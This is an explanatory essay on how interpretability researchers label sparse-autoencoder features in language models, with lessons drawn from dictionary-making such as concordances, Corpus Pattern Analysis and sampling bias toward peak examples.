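# What dictionary-making teaches about labelling learned features from text examples

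## How a learned feature gets its label from text examples

Automated feature labelling is a technique from interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. It is used to describe what goes on inside a language model, an AI system that predicts how a text continues. Researchers break the model's internal state into many thousands of components, called features, each of which is active on only some passages of text. They then collect passages on which a given feature is active and have another language model write a short label for it, such as "DNA sequences" or "misspelled words".

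Lexicographers, the people who write dictionaries, do a similar job. They gather lines of text in which a word occurs, sort the lines by what the word means in each, and write a definition for each group. They have done this work for much longer than interpretability researchers have, and have written a lot about how it goes wrong.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers. The single units that produce these numbers, called neurons, are often hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper suggests this happens because a model represents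 more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own weighted mix of many neurons. Such a mix is a direction in the space of possible internal states. A direction of this kind is called a feature, and its activation is the number that measures how strongly it responds at a given token.

To find the directions, researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features. If x is the internal state at one token, the SAE computes

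f = ReLU(E x + a)  and then  x̂ = D f + b

The first step is the encoder. It multiplies x by a table of learned weights E, adds an offset a, and replaces every negative result with zero (that is all ReLU does). The outcome, f, holds one activation per feature. In the second step the decoder rebuilds the state: each column of D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus an offset b. Training pushes down the quantity

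‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term is the error of the rebuilt state and the second a charge on every unit of activation. A larger λ makes activation more expensive, so the SAE gets by with fewer active features. Typically fewer than 1% are active on any one input, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*. There are variants. Some SAEs drop the charge and simply keep a fixed number of the largest activations, and a relative of the SAE, the transcoder, learns to reproduce what a component of the model does to its input instead of rebuilding a single state.

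The SAE is trained only to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features, so the features it produces have numbers but no labels. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features this way. A person or an automated system then has to work out what each one stands for.

### From activations to a label

Suppose nobody has looked yet at feature 20,417 of some SAE. This feature and everything it responds to below are invented. The pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) would handle it as follows.

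They run a large corpus of text through the model and record the activation of every feature at every token. Their corpus had ten million tokens, which provides few examples of rare features. In one SAE with 131,000 features, about 30% were active 200 times or fewer and 15% were never active.

Next they pick 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, in which feature 20,417 was active. Other researchers show fewer. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) describe the ten most strongly active passages as the standard choice. The label changes depending on whether researchers show only these peak examples or typical ones from the feature's whole range.

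They then put double angle brackets around the active tokens, list the activations after each passage, and send the results to the explainer, the language model that writes the label. They instruct it to describe concisely what the marked text has in common, without listing several possible interpretations, and allow it to ignore uninformative examples. Van der Ben and colleagues ask for one or two sentences and also tell the explainer to say when the pattern is unclear.

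The right-hand column below holds six passages that an explainer might receive for feature 20,417, with the active tokens in bold and the peak activation in brackets. The left-hand column holds six lines from a concordance, which lexicographers use to see every occurrence of a word in a corpus, one per line, with its context. These lines are also invented.

| | Concordance for *settle* | Examples for feature 20,417 |
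|---|---|---|
| 1 | the insurer offered to **settle** the claim before trial | the port and the union **reached a deal** after nine days (9.1) |
| 2 | two cousins met to **settle** a quarrel over the farm | the neighbours **settled** their argument about the hedge (8.7) |
| 3 | let the sediment **settle** before you pour the wine | both commanders signed the **truce** at dawn (8.2) |
| 4 | most of the newcomers **settle** near the river mouth | in March she **dropped the lawsuit** against her publisher (6.0) |
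| 5 | he went back to the bar to **settle** the bill | the sisters finally **made up** over a pot of tea (4.4) |
| 6 | the two firms may yet **settle** out of court | the committee **agreed** on a date for the picnic (1.3) |

A lexicographer reading the left column would probably group lines 1, 2 and 6 under something like "end a dispute", then decide whether paying a bill belongs with them. An explainer reading the right column might well label the feature "the end of a dispute". Both see a highlighted item in each line, with a few words on either side and no definition, and must work out what the lines share. The last example on the right fits the label badly, since nobody had quarrelled about the picnic.

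### Precision and recall

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a label as a hypothesis about when a feature will be active. As a hypothesis, it can be wrong about passages that the explainer never saw. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier, meaning that someone who has only the label should be able to sort new passages by whether the feature is active.

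Sorting passages by a label can produce two kinds of error, which precision and recall measure. Precision is the share of passages picked out by the label that activate the feature. Recall is the share of passages activating the feature that the label picks out. Suppose feature 20,417 is active in 50 of 100 new passages. The label "lawsuits settled out of court" might pick out 15 passages, all correctly, for 100% precision but only 30% recall. "People agreeing about something" might pick out 80, 48 of them correctly, for 60% precision and 96% recall. "The end of a dispute" might pick out 45, 42 of them correctly, for 93% precision and 84% recall.

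In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a feature in a real model that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 paper, had set the strictest version of this standard by treating a label as the claim that a neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others.

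A label's precision is hard to test with random passages. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of text, so a random inactive passage is usually unrelated to the label. A paragraph about gardening, for example, does not help anyone tell "the end of a dispute" from "agreement". The test needs passages that are close to the label's meaning but leave the feature inactive, such as one about the picnic committee.

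### Four ways to score a label

In practice, a second language model, called the scorer, does the sorting. Van der Ben and colleagues compared four common scores and found that each was unstable in a different way.

| Score | What the scorer sees | What it predicts | Measure | Chance result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the label and plain text | the activation at each token, from 0 to 10 | correlation with the real activations | 0 |
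| Detection | the label and a mix of active and inactive passages | whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | the label and passages with tokens marked, some of them wrongly | whether the marks are on the right tokens | AUC | 0.5 |
| Purity | the label and a set of passages | how clearly each passage expresses the labelled concept: 0, 1 or 2 | average precision | about the share of passages that express the concept |

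AUC is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues checked this by assigning labels to features at random. The median score was 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing, compared with 0.74 and 0.76 respectively for the labels their explainer wrote.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation, the oldest of the four methods, for neurons. EleutherAI objects that simulation favours recall, since a scorer that predicts activity on every "stop" will still get a high correlation for the feature that needs "don't" or "won't" in front. Detection is less sensitive to position because the scorer need not find the token responsible. Fuzzing tests whether the scorer can tell which tokens are correctly marked. On Neuronpedia, a public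 website of features and their labels, the wrong marks in this test fall on random tokens.

The same label can score well on one test and badly on another. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature labelled as web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because a marked web address is easy to tell from a marked piece of ordinary prose. It scored only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address activated the feature. Another feature, labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could see that a marked "is" fitted the label, but in detection, where nothing was marked, it could not tell which of the many sentences containing "is" the label referred to.

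Purity is measured in the opposite direction, from the concept to the activations. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) has the scorer rate passages for the concept, discards the doubtful ones (those rated 1), and ranks the rest by how strongly they activated the feature. It then goes down the ranking and, at each passage that expresses the concept, computes the share of passages so far that express it. Purity is the average of these shares, known as average precision. If the five most active passages for feature 20,417 were, in order, dispute, dispute, recipe, dispute and recipe, with no disputes ranked lower, the shares would be 1, 1 and 3/4, and the purity 0.92. Low purity means that unrelated passages also activate the feature strongly, as happens when a feature has several meanings and the label covers one of them.

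### From hand inspection to millions of labels

Before 2023 people did this work by eye, one neuron at a time. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI then used GPT-4 to write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. It also reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than humans did. Leo Gao, a member of the team, found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the labels tended to be too broad.

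Part of the trouble was that the neurons themselves were harder to interpret than features. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues had one annotator grade the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which, using passages from the full range of activations. The median grade for neurons was 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. For features it was 12, on a scale where they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The only annotator was also one of the paper's authors, but the automated test gave a similar result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote labels from examples and used them to predict activations on 540 unseen tokens per feature, and its predictions were much better for features than for neurons.

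In 2024 researchers trained SAEs on far larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and cost became the obstacle to labelling their features. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with an open model would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation, which requires a prediction for every token. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its pipeline, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. The lower costs made it practical to label every feature in an SAE, and Paulo and colleagues went on to label millions.

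### Labelling in 2026

Researchers still use the basic method but choose the passages more carefully. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, gives the explainer up to ten of the most active passages plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and the explainer writes one sentence. Two models from different developers, Qwen and Mistral, each write labels and test the other's. The test passages come from separate articles and include up to 50 in which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. Random passages seldom provide such close misses.

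Many researchers now let the explainer run experiments too. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a language-model agent proposes several hypotheses about a feature, refines them and ranks them. Passages show only what activates a feature, and for some features the effect on the model's output is more informative. Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose passages had no simple pattern, but which made the model produce words related to reputation. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore also changes the feature's activation, observes what the model writes, and revises its explanation of both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the output.

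People still inspect features by hand, but only a small fraction of them. SAEs now commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and Kim and colleagues note that studies with manual inspection typically cover around a hundred. Their own system, DECODE, runs three explainers and three scores on every feature and directs an expert to the cases most worth reading. A classifier then extends the expert's verdicts to the remaining features. Lamsiyah and colleagues, surveying 138 SAE studies, grade the evidence for labels. They count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected active passages, and moderately supported if it predicts activity on unseen passages. The top grade goes only to labels that also hold up against close misses and distinguish the feature from its neighbours.

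One new method, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), labels features without text examples. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model's internal state and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature in words. The trained system also labels features that were not in its training data, including features from other SAEs. Meng and colleagues note that most labels still come from observing when a feature is active.

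## How lexicographers get from concordance lines to word senses

### From paper slips to the corpus

For about two centuries, lexicographers took most of their evidence from citation slips. When a reader noticed an interesting use of a word in a book, they copied out the sentence, and an editor later sorted the slips for each word into meanings. But people notice and remember odd uses of words more readily than ordinary ones, according to DARIAH-Campus' training course *Introduction to Corpus-Based Lexicographic Practice*. James Murray, who edited the *Oxford English Dictionary*, complained of this bias in his own readers' slips.

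A concordance avoids this problem because a computer finds every occurrence of a word, including the dull ones. The University of Birmingham and the publisher Collins set up the COBUILD project in 1980 to write dictionaries from this kind of evidence. Its 1987 dictionary was the first to be based entirely on a corpus, according to *Linguistic Corpora And Lexicography* (2008). Krishnamurthy writes in *Change and Continuity at COBUILD (1986-1996)* that the lexicographers analysed 7.3 million words in detail and later checked their work against 20 million. Until 1985 they read the lines on paper, 56 to a page, sorted by the words to the right of the keyword. With the lines in this order, it was fairly easy to see which nouns followed an adjective, but much harder to see what tended to come before it.

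Oxford University Press and the computer company Digital Equipment Corporation began a more rigorous project called Hector in 1990. Glassman, Grinberg and colleagues (1992) write in *Hector* that COBUILD's lexicographers had gone through printouts, highlighted a handful of lines and thrown the paper away. Hector's lexicographers instead worked on screen and linked each occurrence of a word to one of the senses in their draft entry.

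Glassman and colleagues give a simplified example with the noun *tap*. A lexicographer reads some concordance lines and sketches three senses, which she names CLICK (a small sharp sound), VALVE (the thing water comes out of) and SPY (a listening device). She guesses that *tap* before *water* is always VALVE, searches for that combination, reads the results and tags them all. Then she does the same for *tap* before any form of *dance*, which she tags as CLICK. After these two searches, she has tagged 52 occurrences and has 513 left.

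They also found that a corpus can mislead people who read it carefully. Newspapers had reprinted some stories as many as sixteen times. One story used *perch* and *pope* in neighbouring sentences, and if enough copies had stayed in the corpus, the two words would have seemed to belong together. An explainer could make the same mistake when labelling a feature, by counting ten copies of one press release as ten pieces of evidence.

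### Kilgarriff's four stages

In the corpus method as Kilgarriff (2008), in *I don't believe in word senses*, describes it, the lexicographer

1. calls up a concordance for the word;
2. divides the lines into clusters, so that the lines in each have much in common with each other and little with the rest;
3. works out what makes the lines in each cluster belong together, and rearranges the clusters if necessary;
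4. writes this up in the restricted language of a dictionary definition.

Lexicographers may sort the lines into clusters without knowing exactly what criteria they are using. Kilgarriff therefore regards working out what unites a cluster as a fallible attempt to reconstruct those criteria. The lexicographer writes the definition after that, and it can be wrong even if the sorting was good. According to Kilgarriff, two uses belong to the same sense in a particular dictionary if, and only if, its lexicographer would have put them in the same cluster.

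The verb *burn* shows how a good cluster can get a bad description. People burn up energy and food, and the two uses clearly belong together. In *Methodological aspects of Corpus Pattern Analysis*, El Maarouf considers what to call the things burnt. "Entity" would cover energy and food, but it would also cover tables and ideas, which people don't burn up by exercising. El Maarouf prefers the less elegant but more accurate "energy or food".

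Another mistake is to define a word's surroundings instead of the word itself. Hanks's *Mapping Meaning onto Use* describes a draft definition of *throw* as behaving in a wild and uncontrolled manner. The lexicographer who wrote it had been looking at *throw a fit* and *throw a wobbly*, where the wildness comes from the whole phrase. An editor caught the error before publication. Hanks's remedy is to group the lines first by context, meaning the grammar and the neighbouring words, and then decide which groups share a meaning. Grouping by context first is useful because anyone can check which words appear next to each other, while the meaning depends on the reader's interpretation.

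The usual way of labelling features leaves out the sorting. The explainer immediately describes what the passages have in common, which in effect treats each feature as a single cluster. If the passages fall into two groups, a lexicographer would separate them before writing anything, while the explainer has to find a phrase that covers both or ignore one. The explainer also has a harder task than a lexicographer because it has to recover the criteria a neural network used, rather than those behind its own sorting.

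### When a use gets its own sense

Under Kilgarriff's test, a cluster becomes a sense only if the use it shows is frequent enough and hard enough to predict from the word's other uses. A use is predictable to the extent that people who meet it for the first time can understand it, including its connotations. Each dictionary sets its own thresholds for frequency and predictability.

He tries this on *handbag*, which looks like a word with one meaning. The Longman learners' dictionary defines it as a small bag in which women carry money and personal things. The British National Corpus, 100 million words of British English, has 715 examples, counting plurals and three uses as a verb. In most of them somebody puts something into a handbag, looks for something in one, or buys, loses or steals one. A couple of dozen fit the definition only loosely or not at all. Here are some of them.

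| Use | Example | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| part of a shop | a woman at work "moved from handbags through gifts" | shops name departments after their goods |
| Margaret Thatcher's way with opponents | she hits institutions with her handbag | her reputation as prime minister |
| weapon | a scuffle between footballers was "handbags at 10 paces" | how people describe duels, and that handbags can be comic weapons |
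| set phrase | to "dance round your handbag" | what certain groups of women did at discos |
| kind of music | "Handbag DJs" | the phrase about dancing |

Kilgarriff thinks there is a case for listing the weapon and music uses of "handbag" as senses, because the ordinary meaning does not fully predict either. Briefcases would make equally good weapons, but "briefcases at ten paces" would not get the same laugh. Dictionaries leave these uses out mainly because they are rare. Around 97% of the examples refer to ordinary handbags. The dancing phrase occurs in full only twice, and the music was a fashion of 1990–91. The weapon use is rather more common, but the weapon is still a small bag in which a woman carries things, so the definition still applies.

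The answer would be different in another corpus. A dictionary of 1990s music journalism would include the music sense. Kilgarriff uses examples like this to argue that senses exist only relative to a purpose.

If *handbag* were a feature, the label "small bag for personal things" would have a recall of about 97%. A score that high would give no reason to suspect that the uses in the table exist.

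### Corpus Pattern Analysis

Patrick Hanks was an editor at COBUILD from 1983 to 1990 and then one of the leaders of Hector (Hanks, *Curriculum vitae*, 2022). He later drew on both projects to develop a stricter procedure called Corpus Pattern Analysis. The lexicographer looks for a word's patterns of use and attaches a meaning to each pattern instead of to the word alone.

Hanks uses the verb *toast* as an example in *Corpus Pattern Analysis*. People toast bread, muffins and bagels by heating them, and they toast bridesmaids, victories and absent friends by raising a glass. The grammar is the same in both uses, so readers tell the two meanings apart by the kind of thing that gets toasted. The dictionary entry should record this for each meaning.

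To find the patterns, the lexicographer skims the concordance for a general impression and then draws a random sample of 200 to 1,000 lines. Some sampling is now unavoidable because even fairly uncommon words can have tens of thousands of examples, according to Collins' project history, *COBUILD*. *Validation of Corpus Pattern Analysis* (Cinkova and Hanks, 2010) sets the standard sample for verbs at 250 lines. The lexicographer doubles it if the verb turns out to have more than 25 patterns, and doubles it again if there are more than 50. Most verbs have only a few patterns, but *take* has over 200.

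The lexicographer must then put every line in the sample into one of seven classes, including the awkward ones.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | a use that fits one of the word's regular patterns | taking documents out of a filing cabinet |
| Exploitation | an unusual use that plays on a regular pattern | taking information out of a filing cabinet |
| Alternation | a regular substitution within a pattern | achievements in place of people |
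| Name | the word as part of a name | Midnight Storm, a racehorse |
| Mention | a sentence about the word | a remark on the idiom *grasp the nettle* |
| Mistake | a slip of the pen or keyboard | *leaned* typed for *learned* |
| Unassignable | a line that fits nowhere | |

Hector had used similar tags. Its lexicographers could mark names, typing errors and lines they could not assign to a sense, add a question mark when unsure, and join two senses with "OR" when both seemed to apply.

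Classifying odd lines helps lexicographers correct the entry. Cinkova and Hanks point out that if many lines are figurative, the lexicographer may have missed a pattern. If many have the right meaning but an unexpected subject or object, the pattern may be too narrow. They give the example of a plot that "had arrived at Beirut". Plots do not normally arrive anywhere, but the meaning is clear, so the line goes under the ordinary pattern for *arrive* with a note that its subject is odd. When in strong doubt, they prefer to call a line unclassifiable rather than force it into a pattern.

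Other people then test the entry. Three annotators at ÚFAL, a computational linguistics institute in Prague, use the entry and its reference sample, usually 250 lines, to classify 50 new lines. A lexicographer studies their disagreements and revises the entry.

### Normal uses and possible uses

Counting lines also shows how common each pattern is, which older dictionaries seldom show. The verb *hazard* has *guess* as its object in over 40% of British uses and nearly 80% of American ones. People also hazard opinions, conjectures and definitions, but Hanks argues that these uses get their meaning by analogy with *hazard a guess*. Some dictionaries from before the corpus era omit the phrase, and later ones give it as an example without marking it as special.

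Hanks blames this on the belief that a dictionary must cover every possible use of a word. He would rather describe the normal uses. He thinks that when a learner asks whether one can say something in English, the teacher should say whether it is normal.

Trying to cover every use can also lead lexicographers to treat a one-off as a rule. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has *riddle* as a noun for a hole made by a bullet, and Merriam-Webster has *newspaper* as a verb for working as a journalist. According to Hanks in *Corpus-driven Lexical Analysis*, both entries record a creative use as a convention.

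Intuition is a poor guide to which uses of a word are normal. El Maarouf found that the largest pattern in a sample of *burn*, at 19%, is people setting fire to objects or buildings. No single noun stands out in this pattern because the people and the things they burn are so varied. The pattern in which a fire or a light burns makes up only about 6% of the sample, even though *fire* is the verb's most frequent subject and probably the first thing that comes to mind.

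Lexicographers also need to check which texts their counts come from. Hanks (2008), in *The Lexicographical Legacy of John Sinclair*, goes through the 319 examples of *incarnation* in the British National Corpus, including 49 of *incarnation of* something and 31 of *previous incarnation*. There are also ten of *the story of the Incarnation*, but all ten come from the same text, so they are weak evidence that it is a set phrase.

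All this is hard to reconcile with the strict standard that a label must cover all the texts that activate a neuron and no others. Hanks thinks "all and only" definitions are a mistake for words, since people extend a word by analogy from its typical uses. If features work similarly, a label could describe the typical cases well and still be marked down on atypical ones. It might be more useful to say what usually activates the feature, how often, and what else does.

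### The seven classes applied to a feature

Feature 20,417, the invented feature from the previous section, had the label "the end of a dispute". Suppose someone draws a random sample of 200 passages on which it is active and classifies each one. The results below are also invented.

| Class | Passages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm: people end a dispute | 139 | the brothers **buried the hatchet** at last |
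| Norm: people agree, with no dispute beforehand | 17 | we **agreed** to meet at noon |
| Alternation: the dispute is the subject | 19 | the strike **ended** on Friday |
| Exploitation | 10 | my stomach and the curry **came to terms** |
| Name | 5 | **Truce** won the 3.15 at Ripon |
| Mention | 2 | *truce* rhymes with *goose* |
| Mistake | 2 | she vanished without a **truce** |
| Unassignable | 6 | a row of dashes in a table of tide times |

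The label covers the main norm, the alternations and, if the scorer is lenient, the exploitations. Together these account for 168 of the 200 passages, or 84%. It is a good label, and most researchers would be happy to accept it.

The remaining 32 passages are of several kinds. In 17 of them, people simply agree about something. This pattern is regular and readers wouldn't expect it from the label, so by Kilgarriff's test it probably deserves a mention.

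Only nine passages are names, mentions or mistakes. A lexicographer would set them aside, because a racehorse called Truce is no evidence of what *truce* means. For labelling a feature, however, they may be the most informative lines in the sample. Nobody ends a dispute in any of them, but all nine contain the word *truce*, which suggests that the feature responds partly to the word itself, whatever its role in the sentence. An explainer that is allowed to ignore uninformative examples could easily discard these nine.

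A dictionary-style entry for the feature might then read: "Usually the end of a dispute (84%); sometimes an agreement with no dispute (about 9%); also the word *truce* in names, misprints and remarks about the word. A few cases unexplained." This is longer and less tidy than a normal label, but a researcher can test it. If the part about *truce* is right, the feature will be active on a sentence about a boat called Truce.

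Doing this for an SAE with 100,000 features, at 200 passages each, would mean reading 20 million passages, which nobody could do by hand. A language model would have to classify the passages, and people would have to check some of its work.

### Where features differ from words

Each line of a concordance counts once because a word is either in a sentence or not. A feature can be active to any degree, so there is no such obvious rule for counting its passages. Suppose the 17 passages about simple agreement have an average activation of 1.5, the 168 that fit the label average 5, and the other 15 average 4. The passages about agreement are 8.5% of the sample but only about 3% of the total activation (25.5 out of 925.5). Whether they matter depends on whether weak activations affect what the model does, which a list of passages cannot show. Random sampling and classifying every line still make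 sense for features, but the percentages need more care than a lexicographer's. Each passage should be listed with its activation so that readers can count by passage or by total activation.

Lexicographers can also use their own knowledge of the language as they sort concordance lines, and if a dictionary gets a common word wrong, millions of speakers can object. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of a model's features, so an explainer can understand every passage and still have no idea why the feature was active.

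Speakers are less reliable judges of word senses than one might expect. Linguists have a test for whether a word has two meanings. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" cannot mean that one brought a fish and the other a medieval weapon, so *pike* has two. It is less clear whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" can mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food. Kilgarriff found little evidence that such tests settle unclear cases, and notes that different people may give different answers, or the same person may judge one sentence differently from another.

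Researchers can write a new sentence, run it through the model and read off the feature's activation, which gives them a definite answer even for a sentence that no corpus contains. ÚFAL's practice of testing an entry on fresh lines and then revising it therefore works well for features, with activations replacing the annotators' judgements. Kilgarriff's predictability test needs a small change. He asks whether a reader who knows a word's other uses would understand a given one. For a feature, the test is whether someone who knows the label would expect a given passage to activate it. Activations can show that "the end of a dispute" is wrong about the picnic committee, but a person or an explainer still has to think of better wording.

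Features also affect what the model writes, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the passages that activate them. Nothing in a concordance corresponds to these effects, and even a perfect classification of 200 passages would describe only what activates the feature. Lexicography is little help in designing experiments that reveal the effects.

Finally, a feature may not mean anything that a person could put into words. Lexicographers can assume that a common word means something, because people keep using it to communicate. A feature only has to help the SAE rebuild the model's internal state, and it can do that without matching any human concept. Trying to define every feature, as lexicographers do with words, therefore risks giving some features meanings they don't have.

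Some lexicographers distrust the habit of listing separate meanings, even for words. In Kilgarriff's account, publishers and buyers expect such a list, so lexicographers have to write as if every word had separate meanings, whether or not they believe it. A labelling pipeline that requires a label for every feature puts similar pressure on the explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues relieve some of that pressure by instructing their explainer to flag unclear patterns. The unassignable class would go further by counting the passages left unexplained. Six out of 200 would be no reason to doubt a label, but with 120 it would be better to leave the feature unlabelled.

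## Sampling experiments: labels from peak examples and from typical ones

### Murray's missing slips

When James Murray became editor of the *Oxford English Dictionary* in 1879, he found about 50 slips for *abusion*, an obsolete word for misuse, and fewer than five for *abuse*. According to *Issues and problems (OED1)*, a history of the first edition's difficulties, readers were following instructions from 1859 to check each book against certain standard texts and copy out only the words those texts lacked. They therefore passed over common words, which were already in the Bible or Burke, and Murray's staff lost hours looking for examples of them.

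Murray rewrote the instructions. Instruction 5 still asked for a quotation for every word that struck the reader as rare, old-fashioned, new or peculiar. Instruction 7 asked for as many quotations as possible for ordinary words, especially where the context helped to explain the meaning. *Directions to readers 1879* notes that Murray was still often short of quotations for ordinary words and had to make some up, which he marked "Mod." for "modern".

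Readers also missed familiar words in unfamiliar roles. The first edition dated the verb *mirror* to a poem Keats published in 1820. In 2002 the dictionary's revisers found it in works by Nashe (1592) and Hoccleve (around 1410). The first edition's lexicographers had read these works and quoted them for other words.

A concordance lists every use of a word in a corpus, including those a reader would overlook, and a random sample of its lines gives each one the same chance of selection. Instruction 7 also biases the selection in another way, by favouring quotations that explain the word. These quotations illustrate a definition well, but a lexicographer who wrote the definition from them alone would see the word only where its meaning was plainest.

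Peak examples have a similar bias. They are chosen because the feature is most active on them, not because they are striking, but they are often the clearest cases. If a feature is active on 10,000 passages and the explainer is given only the top ten, it gets an unrepresentative 0.1% of the evidence.

### One neuron in three corpora

Peak examples can mislead even when they share an obvious pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and looked at the ones that activated each neuron most strongly.

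For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked what various songs meant. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. In the top sentences from novels, people took things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one source would have had a convincing label, but the label would have differed from source to source.

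To find out how common this was, two annotators examined sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. The annotators knew each set's source, but not whether its sentences were peak examples or chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of peak examples (80%) and in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). Across the four sources, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The annotators also looked at peak examples for directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen at random. They found patterns in 27 of 33 sets (82%), so a random direction looked just as meaningful as a neuron. This is partly because BERT represents similar sentences by similar internal states, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction stands for anything. The four sources also occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, which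 is why the resemblance changes from one source to the next.

This was a small study of an old model, and SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. The choice of corpus can also matter less than it did here. Paulo and colleagues labelled SAE features with passages from two large text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, and got median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. But both collections are broad mixtures, so they differ much less than Quora and novels do. Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to test any interpretation on several datasets is still good, especially since van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for individual SAE features also change with the corpus.

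### What happens at weaker activations

Within a single corpus, peak examples may give little information about the weaker activations, which are usually far more numerous. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose four features with straightforward labels from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They took roughly 1,000 activations of each feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text matched the label. Then they compared the grades at different levels of activation.

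The passages with strong activations all matched their labels well, and the match worsened as activation fell. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

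Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly. The label may also be slightly wrong, with the error showing only at lower activations. Better sampling could fix only the last of these.

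*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical response, estimates that the "Golden Gate Bridge" label fits less than 10% of that feature's activations, and compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". The estimate is rough because the critic read it off Anthropic's graph by eye. If it is about right, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active.

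The critic also objects to how Anthropic displayed examples. Its feature browser divided the activation range into intervals of equal width and showed samples from each. Strong activations are rare, so the top interval can take up as much of the screen as the bottom one even though it contains a tiny fraction of the passages. The critic suggests printing each interval's share of activations beside it.

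An invented example shows how much a test on peaks can miss. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 passages, of which 300 are peaks and 9,700 are weaker. Its label fits all 300 peaks and 40% of the others, which is 3,880 passages. The label's recall is

(300 + 3,880) / 10,000 = 41.8%

or about 42%. Yet a researcher who tests the label only on peaks will find that it fits every time. Testing more peaks would not help, since the label fits all of them.

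Some current work still scores features this way. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the passages that most strongly activate each of 100 randomly chosen features, describes the feature and scores its interpretability. The score therefore depends on the same kind of passages as the description, so a feature like the invented one could get the highest score.

### Peak, random and quantile samples

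Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing passages for the explainer. They took more than 500 features from an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. For each feature, the explainer wrote one label from the most active passages, one from a random sample of active passages, and one from a sample spread evenly over quantiles, which are equal-sized groups of passages ranked by activation.

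They then tested every label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. Ten of the active passages came from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The table gives the median scores. The embedding score, a test that takes less compute, uses a small model to measure how similar each passage is to the label.

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
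|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels from peak examples scored slightly lower on fuzzing and detection, and slightly higher on the embedding score. These gaps are small compared with the differences between features. With random sampling, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.68 to 0.86. The gaps are about as large as the gain from showing the explainer 40 passages instead of ten, which raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76 and the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74.

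Random and quantile samples gave similar results, as expected. Each tenth of the ranking contains the same number of passages, so taking equally from every tenth gives roughly the same mix as a random draw does on average. Both methods show the explainer typical examples, but the mix varies less by chance with the quantile method.

The medians also don't show that labels from peak examples were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the active ones, particularly those with weak activations. These differences partly cancel out in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. The invented label with 42% recall would score 71% on such a test if it never picked out an inactive passage. That is close to the median detection score for peak labels, although a label could also reach 71% with a different mix of errors.

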